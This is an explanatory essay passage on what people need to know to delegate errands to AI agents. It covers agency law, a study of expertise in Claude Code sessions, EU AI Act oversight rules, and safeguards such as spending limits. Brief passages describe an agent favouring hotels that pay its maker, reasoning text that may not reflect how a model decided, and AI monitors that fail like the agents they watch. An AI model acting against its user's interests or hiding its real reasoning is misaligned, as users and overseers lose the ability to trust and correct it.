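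The law provides some of this protection for ordinary errands. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and company directors. Lawyers also call these people agents, and have developed rules for them over centuries. Kolt uses these rules to identify what can go wrong when people delegate and which remedies might still work, without arguing that the rules already bind software, which isn't a legal person.

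If the consultant's human assistant books her trip, he owes her several duties under American agency law. He must make a reasonable effort to tell her facts she would want to know, such as that the ticket is non-refundable. He must follow her instructions, interpret them reasonably and, in some circumstances, ask what she meant. He must be loyal, so he can't take a secret commission from a hotel or use her confidential information for someone else's benefit. He usually can't pass the job to someone else without her consent.

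She needs these protections because no instruction covers everything. Kolt imagines someone who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million by selling things online. The instruction doesn't specify which products it may sell, whom it may sell them to or how it may advertise. A human agent has to fill such gaps in the client's interest, so the client doesn't need to forbid every bad idea in advance. An AI agent may fill them sensibly too, but it has no legal duty to. Kolt adds that the private companies that build the most advanced agents may have different interests from the user's. For example, a booking agent might favour hotels that pay its maker.

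People usually enforce an agent's duties through rewards and punishments, which work badly on software. A human assistant may work more carefully to earn a bonus or keep his job, but a program doesn't want money or fear prison. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that programming an AI agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Rewards may also address the wrong problem. Human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, but AI agents often do harm because they can't manage an unfamiliar task, which a bonus wouldn't help them do.

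The prospects for supervision are more mixed. An AI agent can keep a detailed record of everything it does, which few human assistants would tolerate, and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on a person. But it may work faster than anyone can read the record. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but Kolt warns that this text may not reflect how they reached a decision. Kolt sees promise in having other AI systems monitor agents, as automatic reviewers now do, but points out that these systems can fail in the same ways.

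| Safeguard | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report important facts | Yes, in law | None of its own, though designers can make it report them |
| Duty of loyalty | Yes, in law | None of its own, and its maker may have other interests |
| Rewards and punishments | Pay, dismissal, reputation, lawsuits | None that work on the software itself |
| Supervision | Partial, through results and conversation | Detailed records are possible, but few users could read them all |
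| Someone who has to pay for harm | The assistant or an employer | Often unclear |

Rewards and punishments can still influence the companies behind an agent, since they don't want to lose customers or lawsuits. But it is hard to decide which company should pay. One may have built the language model, another the software around it, and a third may offer the service to the public, while the user gives the instructions. Applying agency law unchanged could make things worse by giving companies a reason to control their software less, because a principal, the person an agent acts for, is less likely to be liable for an agent she doesn't closely control.

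Kolt prefers to ask who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This seems a sensible starting point, though the two questions can have different answers. If the consultant typed the wrong date, she could have prevented the mistake more easily than anyone, but the company can better afford the ticket. Kolt also sees a risk in holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones, as the law does with human specialists. Rich companies might avoid making specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

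The comparison with pilots and doctors therefore justifies relying on an agent where similar safeguards exist. A large firm might negotiate some of these safeguards in its contract. Someone using a booking agent at home may have little more than the company's terms of service and her bank's rules on disputed payments.

Before an operation, a surgeon normally explains what it is for, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The patient then decides whether to go ahead. She doesn't have to learn surgery, but she does need to understand what she is agreeing to.

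### Which knowledge went with success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence on which knowledge helps people who delegate to agents. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcript of each session and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they usually corrected the agent or it usually corrected them.

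The rating applied to the task, so the same person could be an expert in one session and a beginner in the next. In an example from the study, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she tells Claude exactly which rules a program must follow to reconcile her accounts, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

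Claude also judged whether users had achieved their goals. A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passed tests, saved work that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. The table gives rates for novices and for users rated intermediate or above. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic adjusted the rates for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

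| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15 per cent | 28–33 per cent |
| At least partial success | 77 per cent | 91–92 per cent |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60 per cent | 80–81 per cent |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19 per cent | 5–7 per cent |

Most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the task. Experts did only a little better than intermediate users. Experts also delegated more at a time, with a typical request setting off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice.

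Working in software seemed to matter less. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing work, or may just be more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied, since saying so counts as evidence of success.

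Occupation is only a rough guide to who can program. A physicist may have written programs for 20 years, and Claude could infer an occupation in only about 70 per cent of sessions. The expertise rating doesn't separate programming from other knowledge either, because on a purely technical task the expertise being rated is programming. The study supports the narrower conclusion that people tend to do better when they know the job they are asking for, whether or not they write software for a living.

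Even this conclusion depends partly on how Anthropic measured expertise and success. A user who asks the agent to run tests may get a higher expertise rating, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed for a verified success. A user may also look more expert in an easy session because there is less to confuse her. The looser measure of success depends less on such evidence and still shows a gap between experts and novices, but Claude made that judgement from the same transcripts used to rate expertise. Nobody assigned people to be experts or novices, so some other difference between them could explain the results.

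Usage logs also end with the session, so they can't show whether anyone later used the program, whether it contained a fault that neither the user nor Claude noticed, or whether it harmed somebody else. They contain only what users typed, so they can't show whether someone who approved a command understood its risks. Anthropic left out sessions in which the agent ran without a conversation with a user, where people have the fewest chances to check.

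### Goals, limits and signs of trouble

In the sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and about 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user who leaves most of the method to the agent, as these people did, needs a different kind of understanding from someone who does the work herself. She has to be clear about what she wants and recognise when she isn't getting it.

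The goal is harder to state than it seems. Kolt quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people often omit something they care about from a system's objective, and the system may then push the omitted thing to an extreme. If the consultant asks for the cheapest possible trip to Madrid, the agent might book a flight that lands at one in the morning and a hotel an hour from the meeting. She needs to know which of her preferences an agent couldn't guess.

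A person who delegates to an agent can find out what limits she has set without learning anything about language models. For example, she can check whether the agent has her card details and whether it can send emails in her name. Knowing what she can undo takes more knowledge of the task. Someone who has never bought a plane ticket may not realise that many fares are non-refundable, and so wouldn't think to tell the agent to avoid them.

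Like a navigator, a person who delegates to an agent needs to know what to expect in order to notice that something is wrong. She might be suspicious if a flight that usually costs £150 costs £400, if the confirmation shows a day that doesn't fit her meeting, or if the agent reports that it has booked a room but the hotel sends no email. She would miss these signs if she didn't know the usual price, the day of the meeting or that hotels send confirmations.

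This kind of understanding doesn't replace knowledge of the subject, though the coding study suggests that a working knowledge may be enough, if the result carries over to errands like this one. People may also fail to use what they understand. In Yan's experiment, those who had written rules for a simulated assistant still approved most of its unrequested actions when the prompts appeared.

### What European law asks of overseers

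The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this understanding a legal requirement. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to design them so that people can oversee them while they are running. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, and stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.

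The European Commission's *Article 26* in turn requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Under these two articles, overseers need something close to that different kind of understanding, but they don't need to know how to program. Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. For systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, as in recruitment, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but those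 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation weakened the duty to promote AI literacy, which applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. *AI literacy*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the legal definition, which covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of AI, and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Under the old wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, companies that made or used AI had to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on small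 ones.

Booking a flight isn't a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 don't cover the consultant's booking. Under Article 4, her employer has to support her AI literacy if she works for a European company and uses the agent for her job, but nobody has to teach her anything if she uses the same agent to book a holiday. The German engineering association VDE notes that the Act's definition of a "deployer" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

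### What can stand in for understanding

Users who can't or won't learn enough may still be able to delegate safely if something else limits the damage or catches mistakes for them.

Like the automatic trading limit that Knight Capital lacked, a spending limit works even if nobody notices a mistake. If the consultant gives the agent a payment card with a £150 limit, it can't buy the £400 ticket. The bank should enforce the limit, because an agent may overlook one that appears only in its instructions. The limit should apply to total spending rather than to each payment. To choose the figure, she needs to know roughly what the trip should cost. If she sets it low enough to prevent every expensive mistake, the agent won't be able to book the trip. A limit also won't stop the agent from booking the wrong date at an affordable price, or from sending an embarrassing email to her client.

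If she can undo a purchase, she has more time to find a mistake. If the airline lets her cancel free of charge for 24 hours, a check that evening is worth the same £7.20 as a check before payment, but a check two days later is worth nothing. Longer protection may cost more than it saves. Suppose a fully refundable ticket costs £460. She would be paying £60 extra to avoid an expected loss of £8 (2 per cent of £400). She would do better to read the date before the agent pays, although the extra £60 might be worthwhile if the meeting could move. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and the right flight may have sold out by then.

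In a trial run, the agent chooses the flights and fills in the form but stops before paying. The consultant could also test it on past trips for which she knows the right answers. Such tests can easily miss rare mistakes. An agent that gets the date wrong 2 per cent of the time has about a two in three chance of completing 20 trial bookings without an error. She would need 114 trials for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Like a good record, a successful trial gives little evidence of how the agent would handle situations that weren't included, such as a cancelled flight.

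Mathematical proof can rule out certain mistakes. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from those before it. A user can rely on the proof without following it or trusting whoever wrote it, as long as she trusts the checking program and understands what the proof establishes.

A proof about a program may establish less than the person relying on it assumes. Suppose engineers prove that no input up to a fixed size can make a booking program crash from a memory error. The program could still crash on a larger input, or run without crashing and book the wrong flight.

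Engineers might also prove that an agent's payment software can never spend more than £400 in total, but they couldn't prove that 11 March is the right date, because that depends on what the consultant and her client agreed.

Finally, someone else can agree to pay for mistakes. Suppose the company that runs the agent promises to refund any ticket booked for the wrong date. The consultant's check is then worth £7.20 to the company and nothing to her. She may stop checking, but the company now has a reason to build a check into its software and can spread the cost over all its customers. British law on self-driving cars relies on a similar incentive.

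The value of the promise of compensation depends on whether the company can pay and is willing to accept blame. If the consultant claims she asked for 11 March and the company claims she asked for 11 May, they need a record of her request that neither of them could have altered. Smaller or slower harms, such as a hotel that is slightly too far away, may not be worth a claim. Compensation also arrives after the event. If she discovers at the airport on Thursday that her ticket is for Friday, the company can refund the £400, but she will probably miss the meeting.
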